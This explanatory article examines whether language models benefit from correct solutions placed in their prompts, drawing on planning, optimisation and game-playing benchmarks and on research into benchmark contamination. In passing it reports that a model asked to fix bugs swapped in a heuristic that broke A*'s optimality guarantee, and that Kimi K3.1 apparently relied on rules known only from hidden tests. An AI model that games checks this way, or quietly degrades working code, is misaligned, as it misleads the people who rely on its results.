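# Can large language models use a correct solution given in the prompt? Evidence from planning and optimisation tasks

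## What does it mean to use a solution given in the prompt?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. At each step it computes which token, a piece of text a few characters long, is likely to come next. Its output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The context, or prompt, is all the text the model can read while it produces an answer: the user's question, any documents that come with it, and whatever the model has written so far. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes the context as a "working memory", separate from the text the model was trained on.

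A language model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on more data, for example to make it better at following instructions. Reasoning models, which include most of the strongest systems since 2025, are further trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

A correct solution can reach a model through its training data or its context. Researchers call it contamination when test problems or their answers appear in the training data. A solution in the context does not change the model's weights. In-context learning means doing a task better because of examples or information in the context, without further training. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, describe the standard procedure, in which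 the prompt contains several problems, each with its solution, followed by a new problem without a solution. Each problem paired with its solution is called a "shot". In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store of documents for something relevant to the question and adds what it finds to the context before the model answers.

"Using" a solution given in the prompt can mean several different tasks. Doubts about whether models can do this arose when experimenters gave a model the winning program from a logistics tournament. The case called into question the natural expectation that a model unable to work out a good delivery schedule could at least manage once its prompt contained one, or the program that produced it. How widely those doubts apply depends on which task "using" refers to.

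### Planning tasks and optimisation tasks

In a planning task, the model has to find a sequence of permitted actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Bohnet and colleagues give an example from Blocksworld, a standard test problem in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. Block A stands on block B, and block C is on the table. The goal is to have C on B and A on C. Six actions achieve this: lift A off B, put A on the table, pick up C, stack C on B, pick up A, and stack A on C. A specific starting arrangement and goal together make up an instance of the problem. A program can check a plan by applying its actions in order, and a single impossible action makes the plan invalid.

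The goal of an optimisation task is to find the best solution, or at least a good one, among the many that satisfy the constraints. Suppose a company must deliver 30 units to its customers. It can open depot P, which costs 100 to open and 2 per unit delivered, or depot Q, which costs 40 to open and 5 per unit. Either depot can supply all 30 units. P alone costs 160, Q alone costs 190, and opening both costs at least 200. All three choices satisfy the constraints, so they are feasible, but only P alone is optimal. Q alone costs 30 more, which is an optimality gap of 30/160, or about 19%.

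This is a toy version of the facility location problem, one of ten kinds of problem that Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026), in *ConstraintBench*, set for language models. In their general form the cost to minimise is

$$\sum_j \Big( F_j\, o_j + c_j \sum_i q_i\, s_{ij} \Big),$$

where $o_j$ is 1 if depot $j$ opens and 0 if it does not, $F_j$ is the cost of opening it, $c_j$ is its cost per unit, $q_i$ is the demand of customer $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is the share of that demand which depot $j$ serves. The full problem adds capacity limits, maximum distances, and rules such as one that forbids two particular depots from operating together.

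### What the model has to do with the solution

A supplied solution is a correct answer, plan, algorithm, explanation or program that an experimenter or retrieval system puts in the context. The model has to do something different with each form.

| What the prompt contains | In the blocks example | Main operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer to this very instance | The six actions | Copy |
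| A plan for a similar instance | The same six actions, but a fourth block D now sits on C | Adapt |
| A general algorithm | Put every block on the table, then build the goal stack from the bottom up | Execute |
| An explanation of the idea | A block can stay put if it and everything beneath it are already in their final places | Implement |
| A working program | Code that reads any arrangement of blocks and prints a plan | Improve |

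Copying a solution requires only recognising that it fits the problem and reproducing it accurately. Adapting one is harder to define. With D on top of C, the old plan fails at its third action because the hand cannot pick up C, and the repair is to move D to the table first. In the depot problem, if demand falls from 30 units to 15, the old decision to open P still satisfies every constraint, but it now costs 130, while opening Q would cost 115. A checker that tests only the constraints would not detect this.

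Execution means carrying out the steps of a known plan or algorithm. The block algorithm in the table takes no ingenuity, but the model has to track where every block is after each move, and an instance can have hundreds of blocks. If the model may run code, it can write the algorithm as a program and let the computer track the blocks, which turns the job from execution into implementation. Implementation is difficult in a different way, because a correct remark about which blocks can stay put still has to be turned into a program that handles every arrangement.

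When a model starts from a working program, any edit might raise the score or break the code.

Experiments often mix these operations. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates some instances with part of a reference solution fixed in the prompt, so the model has to keep the given values and search for the rest. Many experiments also use an oracle condition, in which the experimenter gives the model correct information that it would otherwise have to find. Poor retrieval therefore can't explain any remaining failures.

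### Uplift, share recovered and the unchanged copy

The simplest measure of help is uplift, the score with the supplied solution minus the score without it. Uplift alone hides how much help was on offer, so a second measure, the share recovered, divides it by the gap between the model's unaided score and the score of the supplied solution itself:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score with solution} - \text{unaided score}}{\text{solution's own score} - \text{unaided score}}.$$

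If a model scores 40 by itself and 55 when its prompt includes a solution that scores 90, the uplift is 15 points. The gap between 40 and 90 is 50 points, so the share recovered is 15/50, or 30%.

The formula has a precedent in research on training strong models with weak supervisors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the "performance gap recovered", which Burns and colleagues defined in 2023 as the strong model's gain over its weak supervisor, divided by the gain that training on correct labels would have brought. The share recovered applies the same arithmetic to prompting rather than training.

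The share recovered is negative when the model does worse with the solution than without it, and exceeds 100% when the model improves on the solution it was given. When the model's unaided score is close to the solution's, small changes in score also change the share a lot. If the model scores 85 unaided and the solution scores 90, a gain of 3 points is a share of 60%. An explanation in words can't be scored directly, so someone has to write a program based on it and score that, and two programmers might well write programs of different quality.

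A third number, the unchanged-copy baseline, is needed to interpret the other two. It is the score obtained by submitting the supplied solution as it stands. If the solution worth 90 is a program for the same task, the baseline is 90, and the model's 55 is 15 points better than its own work but 35 points worse than copying. For a plan from a similar instance, the baseline can be far below the plan's original score. The six block moves are perfect for their own instance but worth nothing once D sits on C. The old depot decision, however, costs only 13% more than the best one after demand has halved, so under a lenient scoring rule a model could return it unchanged and seem to have adapted it.

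### How well models do without help

The better a model scores unaided, the less a supplied solution can help, and unaided scores have risen fast. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The tasks were large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools, and a checking program validated every plan. GPT-5 solved 205 tasks. LAMA, an established classical planner (a program that searches systematically for plans), solved 204 with up to 30 minutes per task. DeepSeek R1 solved 157 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 155. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 500 steps.

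A later version of the study covers a wider range of models. Of the 360 tasks, GPT-3.5 solved none, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best classical planner solved 234. Supplying a valid plan for every task could therefore have raised GPT-3.5's score by up to 100 percentage points, but could raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's by at most 32.

"Unaided" is slightly too strong here, because the prompt always contained two worked plans from other domains, though never a solution in the domain being tested. One of those other domains, Logistics, is fairly similar to the package-delivery domain in the test.

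Corrêa and colleagues also replaced all the names of actions and objects with random strings. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but the number of tasks solved fell to 152 for GPT-5, 146 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 93 for DeepSeek R1. The models evidently drew on the ordinary meaning of words like "stack" and "truck". The wording of a supplied solution may well matter in the same way.

A language model that can plan successfully is not necessarily a sensible choice of planner. Seipp argued that having the model build components of a planner is faster and cheaper, in the abstract of a talk at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning.

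Models looked weaker at optimisation without tools in early 2026. Tso and colleagues gave six models 200 tasks, each with an optimum proved by Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, and asked for the decisions themselves rather than code. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the constraints on 65.0% of tasks, but it also came within 0.1% of the optimum on only 30.5% of all tasks. Results varied widely by problem type. In facility location, 85.0% of the six models' answers were feasible but none were optimal, with a median gap of about 9%. In crew assignment, fewer than 1% were feasible. An optimal solution in the prompt could therefore have helped a lot, though these models have since had several successors.

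Results from later in 2026 are higher, but they come from different tests. Pati and colleagues pose constraint satisfaction problems, where the model must find any solution that meets the constraints or recognise that none exists. Without tools, GPT-5.5 solved 87.6% of their easier set and 66.9% of their harder set. When it could run code, it solved 80.9% of the harder set. Part of the reason the harder set is hard is that they included only problems that at least one leading model had failed.

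When models write programs, their success varies considerably with the type of problem. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) paired NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance, with closely related problems that have one. They also reworded the problems to remove textbook cues. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 94.4% of the easier statements and 68.4% of the NP-complete ones.

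The hardest of these tests is *FrontierOR* (2026), which draws 180 large problems from the operations research literature. A program succeeds on an instance if its solution is feasible, no more than 1% worse than Gurobi's, and found at least as quickly. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) identifies Claude Fable 5 as the strongest model. With a single program per problem, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 39% of the large instances.

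On a subset of 50 hard problems, the best single-program score was higher, at 51%, probably because the selection favoured problems on which Gurobi was slow or ran out of time, which makes Gurobi easier to match. Repeated revision, with test results fed back after each attempt, raised the score on that subset to 78%. This 27-point gain came without any expert's solution in the prompt, so an experiment that supplies a solution and also allows revision needs a comparison run with revision alone.

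## What happened when a model was given a tournament's winning program?

The winning program came from a tournament on the Auction, Pickup and Delivery Problem, in which two delivery companies bid against each other for jobs and then have to carry out the ones they win. The organisers, who published their results in November 2025, wanted to compare programs by language models with programs that students had written in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. In a small experiment at the end, they gave the best student's program to GPT-5 Pro, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5, and asked for improvements, and the new program came 10th.

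### Bids and routes

Each company in a match has two vehicles, which differ in capacity, cost per kilometre and starting city. An auction house offers 50 tasks, and each task is a load of a certain weight to collect in one city and deliver to another. For every task, both companies name the payment they want. The lower bid wins, and the winner receives what it bid. A company must deliver everything it wins, so its profit is

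$$\sum_{t \in W} b_t - C(W),$$

where $W$ is the set of tasks it won, $b_t$ is its winning bid for task $t$, and $C(W)$ is the cost of the routes on which its vehicles deliver them all.

A program that plays this game must plan good routes, deciding which vehicle takes which load and in what order, without exceeding capacity or a time limit. It must also decide what to bid. The least it can accept for a new task without losing money is the task's marginal cost, $C(W \cup \{t\}) - C(W)$. If a half-empty van is already going from Bern to Zurich, a second load for Zurich costs almost nothing extra, while the rival might need a long detour to carry it. A program that bids exactly its marginal cost makes no profit on the task, but bidding much more risks losing it. Some programs track what the rival has won, estimate the rival's marginal cost, and raise their own bid towards that estimate.

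The two problems interact. A program with a poor route planner overestimates its own costs, so it also bids too high.

### The entrants and the ranking

Humans wrote 17 of the programs. Twelve came from students on a postgraduate course at EPFL, a Swiss university, who had two to three weeks to write them alongside their other coursework. The organisers chose eight of these from the top of the course's own tournament and four others that had done well against simple opponents. Members of an EPFL laboratory wrote the remaining five as baselines. One baseline generates ten random tasks, estimates their average marginal cost, and bids that amount for every task in the auction.

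The other 40 programs came from GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. Each model wrote two programs under each of five prompting methods. Two methods used prompts written by different organisers, and a third used GPT-5's rewrite of one of those prompts. In the last two, the model revised one of its own programs, either after seeing its scores in matches against itself or after reading GPT-5's criticism of the code.

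The models made few syntax errors but many logical ones. Their programs overran the time limit, overloaded vehicles, or never delivered tasks they had won. The organisers had each model repair its own bugs, and started again from scratch when many attempts failed to fix a bug. They did not repair the student programs, which forfeited any match in which they crashed.

Each program played every other program twice, with the companies swapped, for 112 matches per tournament. The organisers ran 12 tournaments on simplified road maps of four European countries, about 38,000 matches in all. The best student program won 108.2 of its 112 matches on average, and student programs took the first five places. The best model-written program, by GPT-5 Thinking, came sixth with 95.4 wins. Of the 40 model-written programs, 33 finished below the baseline that bids the same amount for everything. Selection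 explains part of the students' lead, since the organisers entered the best of a class, but it can't explain why most model-written programs finished below that baseline.

### What GPT-5 Pro did with the winner

In the extra experiment, the organisers gave GPT-5 Pro a description of the problem and the winning student's code, and asked it to make whatever improvements it thought necessary to win. Their prompt stressed good bids, efficient routes, profit, time limits and winning the tournament. The resulting program won 89.667 matches on average. The organisers concluded that the model could not make use of a good solution even when it was in the context. They contrasted this with the usual worry about contamination.

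They describe one prompt and one resulting program. They do not describe the edits or establish whether the new program lost because of bad bids, long routes or missed deadlines. They also do not mention whether anyone debugged it as they had debugged the other 40.

The edits clearly made the program worse. An unchanged copy would be expected to match the winner's own score of about 108 wins, which barely varied between tournaments (standard deviation 1.2). The fall to 89.7 wins is far larger than that variation.

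But it doesn't follow that GPT-5 Pro couldn't use the program. To test that, one has to compare the edited program with what the model writes unaided, and the comparison is awkward. The organisers call GPT-5 Pro the best performer in their benchmark, yet their ranking lists only GPT-5 Thinking. The ten programs by GPT-5 Thinking are the nearest substitute. They averaged 75.5 wins, and the edited program finished above eight of them. On that comparison the share recovered is

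$$\frac{89.7 - 75.5}{108.2 - 75.5} \approx 43\%.$$

If the unaided score is instead the best of the ten, with 95.4 wins, the share recovered is about −45%. The average seems fairer, because the edited program was a single attempt. So having the student's code probably helped, but it is unclear how much credit the model deserves, since a careless editor who left most of the code alone could have scored just as well.

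The program also had little room to improve. It already won 108.2 of 112 matches, so changes could gain at most 3.8 wins but could lose up to 108.2, and even a fairly good programmer would be more likely to lower its score than to raise it. As the organisers describe it, the prompt contained no indication that the code had already won, and the request for improvements gave GPT-5 Pro a reason to change something.

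One edited program's result is very weak evidence of how another would do, because two runs of the same method can differ widely. Under the second organiser's prompt, GPT-5 Thinking wrote one program that won 94.6 matches and another that won 59.3. When it revised its code after criticism, the two programs won 83.5 and 25.0.

The 10th place is harder to interpret than the number of wins. Five programs had between 93.2 and 96.5 wins, so seven more wins would have lifted the edited program to fifth. Its opponents were mostly model-written programs, many of them weak, and a stronger field could have produced a different order. *CodeClash* (2025) is a benchmark in which models write and revise game-playing programs over many rounds. One version avoids part of this problem by ranking human-written programs in a fixed ladder, 58 for one game and 264 for another, and scoring a model by the highest-ranked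 program it defeats. The models there also trailed well behind the human experts.

### Models damaged their own programs too

The organisers' ranking allows a useful test that they did not point out. In the two revising methods, each model started from code it had written itself with the first organiser's prompt, without any student's solution. The table gives the average wins per tournament, out of 112, of the two programs in each group.

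| Model | Before revision | Revised after own match scores | Revised after GPT-5's criticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 79.3 | 84.7 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 63.1 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45.9 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.4 | 28.2 | 30.4 |

Seven of the eight averages fell. Two programs per group are too few to trust any single drop, but the pattern makes it much less surprising that GPT-5 Pro's edits lowered the winner's score. When asked to improve working logistics programs, these models tended to make them worse, regardless of who had written them.

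The organisers saw the same thing in a simpler version of the problem, where the program knew all the deliveries in advance and had to find the lowest-cost plan with A\*, a search algorithm. A\* guarantees the lowest-cost plan only if its estimate of the remaining cost never exceeds the true cost. One of Claude's programs initially met this condition. When the organisers asked Claude to fix the bugs that were making its plans suboptimal, without saying what the bugs were, it switched to an estimate that could exceed the true cost.

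### Controls that would separate the explanations

Changing the request could help show whether the model cannot use the solution or damages it when editing. If the prompt gave the winner's record and allowed the model to return the code unchanged, a model that only edits too eagerly should do much better, while one that doesn't recognise a good program should keep rewriting it. Another test could ask for a new program, with the student's code as a reference, and compare the results with new programs written without the reference. This would test whether the model can use the code when it isn't asked to edit it.

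An experimenter could also give GPT-5 Pro a mediocre student program, such as the ninth-best, which won about 64 matches and has plenty of room for improvement. If the model raised that program's score but lowered the winner's, the winner's limited room for improvement would explain much of the original result. As a simple safeguard, the experimenter could play the edited program against the original and keep whichever wins, which would also show whether the model ever makes good edits. To test understanding separately, the experimenter could describe a position in the auction and ask the model what the student's program would bid.

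All of these would need several runs per condition, including runs of the same model unaided. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun with a newer model or a detailed critique of the design, so the experiment is still a single result from a model that has had several successors.

### When the program belongs to the opponent

A model can also use a supplied program as information, without editing it. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 programs that language models had written for *CodeClash*. The programs play four games, including BattleSnake, in which each player steers a snake around a grid. A challenger model had to write a program that would beat one of these programs. In each of five rounds, its program played 30 games against the unchanged target, and the model saw the results and revised its code.

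The prompt came in three versions. In the blind version, the challenger knew only the rules. In the oracle version, it also had the target's source code. The "recovered" version contained an imitation of the target, which a model had written after watching the target play and testing it with opponents the model designed. The researchers picked the targets that models had imitated most closely, so the recovered code was better than usual.

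All five challengers won most often with the true code, less often with the imitation, and least often blind. One of them was GPT-5, from the same family as GPT-5 Pro. This is fairly direct evidence that such models can benefit from a program in their context. GPT-5's advantage over its blind version was large in the first round and then shrank, because the blind version learned enough from its results to catch up. The advantage lasted for DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast, which improved little when blind.

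How the weaker challengers used the code is less clear. In a symmetrical game, a challenger that simply resubmits the target's program should win about half its matches. If a model wins well under half when blind, copying alone would therefore look like a large benefit from knowing the opponent. Rahmani and colleagues don't report how often an exact copy wins. They prompted the challenger to write a robust program first and then refine it with what it learned from the opponent's code, which discourages narrow exploits but doesn't rule out copying.

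They also report that challengers gained most against the targets they had done worst against when blind, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.81 in the oracle condition. Some of this is arithmetic. The gain is the informed win rate minus the blind win rate, so an unluckily low blind score automatically produces a larger gain. If the two win rates vary equally across targets and have correlation $\rho$ with each other, the correlation between the blind rate and the gain is

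$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is −0.71 when the two rates are unrelated and −0.5 when $\rho$ is 0.5. The reported values are in that region. The persistence of the weaker models' advantage from round to round is better evidence that the information itself mattered to them.

The reconstruction part of the study is also relevant to editing, because each of the twelve models tested revised its imitation over five rounds and could compare it with the target's recorded moves. Depending on the model, between 16% and 55% of the imitations ended up further from the target than an earlier version. Some of that is probably noise, because each round used fresh games, but stronger models regressed less often. GPT-5 identified one of its own regressions in BattleSnake and traced it to a rule it had just added.

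### Revising with the rivals' code

In *CATArena* (2026), Fu, Ding and colleagues gave models other programs to use when revising their own. Six models each wrote a program for the same task, and the programs competed. Before the next round, every model received the match logs, the ranking and all its rivals' code. This is a less strict test than the logistics experiment because the model has to work out which program is worth studying, but the ranking makes that easy enough.

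For two tasks, the researchers also ran a version of the second round in which models saw their own logs but no rival's code. One task was Gomoku, a board game won by getting five stones in a row. The other was OIBench, a set of algorithm problems that rewards programs for passing tests quickly. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Gomoku: first program | Gomoku: own logs only | Gomoku: with rivals' code | OIBench: first program | OIBench: own logs only | OIBench: with rivals' code |
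| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Four of the twelve second programs scored higher than the first when the models were given their rivals' code, and four also did without it. This result looks worse when compared with what a model could have scored by submitting a rival's program unchanged. OIBench used the same problems each round, so DeepSeek could have raised its score from 0.10 to about 0.41 by submitting the top-ranked rival's solutions, but it scored zero. In Gomoku, GPT-5 fell from 0.50 to 0.02 although it had access to Qwen's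 program, which had scored 0.83.

Fu and colleagues conclude that most of the models treated their rivals' code as a distraction, and that only Claude and Qwen learned much from it. The conclusion about individual models is shaky, at least for Gomoku. When the researchers repeated the first two rounds four times, the standard deviation of each model's second-round Gomoku rank was between 1.0 and 1.7 places, compared with 1.7 for ranks drawn at random from one to six. The large swings in both directions are still informative, because a model that reliably kept the best program available would not have them.

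In Texas Hold'em poker, Doubao and DeepSeek abandoned their earlier logic when writing their second programs and closely imitated a rival's. Their scores hardly changed over the four rounds, so copying was evidently not enough, either because they imitated the wrong program or because they failed to keep it working. More sensibly, an agent based on Claude searched the tournament report for each program's number of wins, then opened the leaders' code. Its record shows that it planned to learn from that code before rewriting its own.

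The results were worst in chess, where none of the six models improved over the rounds and five got worse. The score compares each program with all versions from every round, so these declines mean that later programs were, on the whole, weaker than the ones they replaced.

### Improving a strong algorithm when the result can be measured

*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (November 2026) is more recent and gives a better picture of editing. It tested whether coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, could improve existing advanced algorithms. One starting point, similar to what GPT-5 Pro received, was a solver derived from the champion's entry in the 2018 ROADEF challenge, an industrial optimisation contest about cutting material with little waste. The original solver wasted 5.957% of the material on average, and the three agents'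 versions wasted between 5.855% and 5.921%.

On the problem from the 2020 contest, the original algorithm produced a valid solution in 39 of 45 runs. Kimi's version did so in 44, and GLM's and DeepSeek's versions did so in all 45. On the 12 instances where every version gave valid solutions, the agents also lowered the average cost by 0.27% to 0.53%. The gains were larger on a standard scheduling problem, where four agents cut the average gap from 3.00% to between 0.98% and 1.66%.

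These scores are from the training instances, which were available while the algorithms were being developed. They show that agents can improve a strong program against a known measure, but not that the improved programs would win on new instances, let alone against rival bidders. The measure is also fixed, whereas in the logistics auction the quality of a bid depends on what the rival does.

The experiment on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, included a control that the logistics experiment lacked. The original algorithm keeps a population of 300 candidate tours and had an average gap of 0.371%. Reducing the population to 100 cut the gap to 0.022%. The agents' gaps were lower still, between 0.003% and 0.008%, but most of the improvement over the original can be had by changing that one setting.

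## How does a solution in the prompt differ from one in the training data?

GPT-5 Pro placed 10th in the logistics tournament even though its prompt contained the winning program. This suggests that leaked solutions in the training data didn't inflate the scores, but only if a solution in the prompt helps at least as much as the same solution in the training data. That is plausible for a single copy of a long program, but recent work on leaked tests gives several reasons to doubt it in general.

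### How answers leak

Training data can contain test answers, verbatim or paraphrased, and an agent allowed to search the web can also find them during the test.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) checked whether four base models, which are pretrained but not trained further, could reproduce test items word for word. The researchers gave each model a few solved problems and one test question, and disabled the signals that normally make it stop after answering. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set that were not in their input. An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer, ignoring case and spacing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems of a programming test in order, including the misspelling "examble" from one of the originals.

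The table gives the share of each test set that leaked in this way.

| Test set | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (short Python problems) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| HumanEval+ (the same problems, new reference programs) | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
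| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers then recomputed each model's average over 20 test sets with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo's average fell by 5.0 points, DeepSeek's by 1.5 and Hy3's by 1.3.

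ERNIE's loss of 16.6 points is the most that the detected leaks could have contributed, because the calculation assumes that the model could not have solved any leaked item by itself. The calculation lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, but such a strong model would surely have solved many of these short problems without having been trained on them. However, the strict matching rule misses many leaks. ERNIE's leak rate on HumanEval+ is only 6.1%, although it can reproduce nearly all of the original HumanEval, so a low rate doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the problems.

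Leaks in the later stages of training are harder to establish. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a 2026 study by Schaeffer and Räuker of the model Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks graded by hidden tests. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules that existed only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor never did. When the experimenters edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 kept applying the old rule. A partial replication with Kimi K3.1 Pro found such statements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted these statements, and at least one example is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks. In a task on harmonising a melody, the model listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but singers' ranges are fairly standard textbook material. These problems don't as easily explain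 the difference between the two models.

### The same problem in other words

Developers usually filter test items out of training data by looking for matching strings of words, which misses reworded copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, searched for such copies in the training data of the language model Olmo 3, which is public. They took 1% of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and used a second model to turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each test problem, they took the 100 passages closest in meaning and asked a language model whether any was equivalent to the problem.

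Every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, had at least one equivalent in the data searched, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The CodeForces figure was 28.4% when the researchers checked only the closest passage, so the result depends heavily on how many passages are checked. A search of the full pretraining data would probably find more equivalents. The researchers also found exact copies of 70% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic in the data for one of Olmo 3's later training stages.

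"Contamination" may be a harsh word for some of this overlap. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program that does the same thing. Somebody very likely wrote that program without knowing the test existed. Any large collection of Python code will contain one like it. Still, the score on that problem is poor evidence that the model can solve something new.

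To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half of a benchmark's problems and tested it on both halves. The fine-tuning data included worked reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. On MBPP, exact copies raised the score by 17 percentage points on the half the model had trained on and by 2 points on the other half. Reworded copies raised it by 9 and 7 points. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, both kinds of copy raised the score by about 20 points on both halves, after training on only 125 problems. On ZebraLogic, exact copies produced large gains, but reworded copies produced almost none.

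Fine-tuning on problems that were only similar hardly raised the scores, which makes it less likely that the gains on the unseen half came from imitating Claude's reasoning rather than from the duplicates. The gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, though HumanEval scores did improve after training on reworded MBPP problems. The model seems to have learned how to solve one particular kind of test problem, rather than just remembering answers or gaining a general skill.

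### What happens to the solution in each case

Suppose a text $s$ contains a solution. In training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction for each token of $s$ with the token that actually comes next, and changes the weights $\theta$ slightly to make the actual token more likely. In its simplest form, the update is

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. After that the text itself is gone. When the model later gets a question $x$, it draws its answer $y$ from $p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$. If $s$ is in the prompt instead, the weights stay as they were and the model answers from $p_{\theta}(y \mid s, x)$, with all of $s$ available at every step.

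One copy of a program in an enormous training set changes the weights very little, and later updates can undo the change. Many copies or rewordings repeatedly push the weights in similar directions. The remaining information is spread across the weights, mixed with everything else the model has learned, and the model may need the right cue to reproduce it. For example, the base models above recited test items after seeing a few others from the same set. A prompt needs only one copy of the solution, which is available exactly as written, but it affects the output only while it is in the context.

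An experimenter knows exactly what a prompt contains and can delete the solution, shorten it or plant an error in it, then run the same question again. Researchers can't look for a solution directly in a model's weights, so they have to infer its presence by getting the model to recite it, or by searching the training data if the developer has published it. The experimenter can also explain in the prompt what the solution is for, whereas training data rarely includes a note that a passage will be useful in a later test.

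Deliberate contamination restores some of this control. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) used three detection methods to check that ten models of 3 to 34 billion weights hadn't already seen five benchmarks. They then contaminated every model with every benchmark in two ways. For mild contamination, they mixed the test items with 20,000 unrelated examples and trained the model on the mixture once, to imitate an accident. For intensive contamination, they trained it on the test items alone three times, to imitate cheating. Accuracy rose significantly in the vast majority of cases, and the models' general language ability stayed about the same.

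Sun and colleagues tested whether 20 methods of rewriting a benchmark, including paraphrase, translation and writing new questions based on the old ones, remove the advantage a model gets from having trained on it. They define a method's resistance as the share of rewritten questions on which contamination doesn't change whether the model is right. If contamination on the original questions changes the result on 15 of 100 rewritten ones, resistance is 0.85. No method had significantly higher resistance across all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged. Some methods may work on particular benchmarks, but what the models gained from training evidently wasn't tied to the exact wording.

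### Examples in context as a test for contamination

Examples in the prompt affect a model differently depending on what it saw in training, and Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, built a detector on that difference. Their method, CoDeC, takes an item $x$ from a dataset and measures how probable the model finds its text, averaged over tokens on a logarithmic scale. It then puts another item from the same dataset in front of $x$ and measures again. The change is

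$$\Delta(x) = \log p_{\text{with context}}(x) - \log p_{\text{alone}}(x),$$

and the contamination score is the share of items for which $\Delta(x)$ is negative. If the extra example lowers the model's confidence on 12 items out of 100, the score is 12%.

An example from a dataset usually helps a model that was not trained on that dataset, because it shows the style and format of what follows. If the model was trained on the dataset, the example adds little of this information and may disrupt recall of the memorised text. Zawalski and colleagues tested a detection method based on this difference on 13 models with known training data. A dataset from the training data scored higher than an unseen one in 99.9% of comparisons, against 89.6% for the best of three older methods. When they fine-tuned models on a dataset, its score rose above 90% every time.

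Training on closely related data can also produce high scores, and some unseen datasets score as high as 60%, partly because their items vary too much to be useful examples for one another. The researchers treat scores above 80% as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

They also compared context with fine-tuning. In one run they added more and more examples to the prompt, and in another they fine-tuned the model, tracking its average confidence in the target text both times. At a moderate learning rate (the step size $\eta$ above, here about $3 \times 10^{-5}$), the two curves nearly coincided, so by this measure, reading examples and training on them have much the same effect. But this only measures how well the model predicts a text, and a model may predict a correct solution with high confidence and still be unable to use it on a new problem.

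### The argument from failure in context

The argument about contamination can now be set out in steps.

1. The model had a correct solution to the task in its prompt.
2. It still scored well below that solution.
3. A solution in the prompt helps a model at least as much as the same solution in its training data.
4. Training on the solution would therefore not have given the model a high score.
5. Contamination therefore can't explain the score the model gets without help.

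The argument seems fair for the logistics tournament. If a student had put the winning program online, training on a copy or two probably wouldn't have helped the models much. But the conclusion isn't very useful, because people worry about contamination when scores are suspiciously high, and most of the model-written programs did badly.

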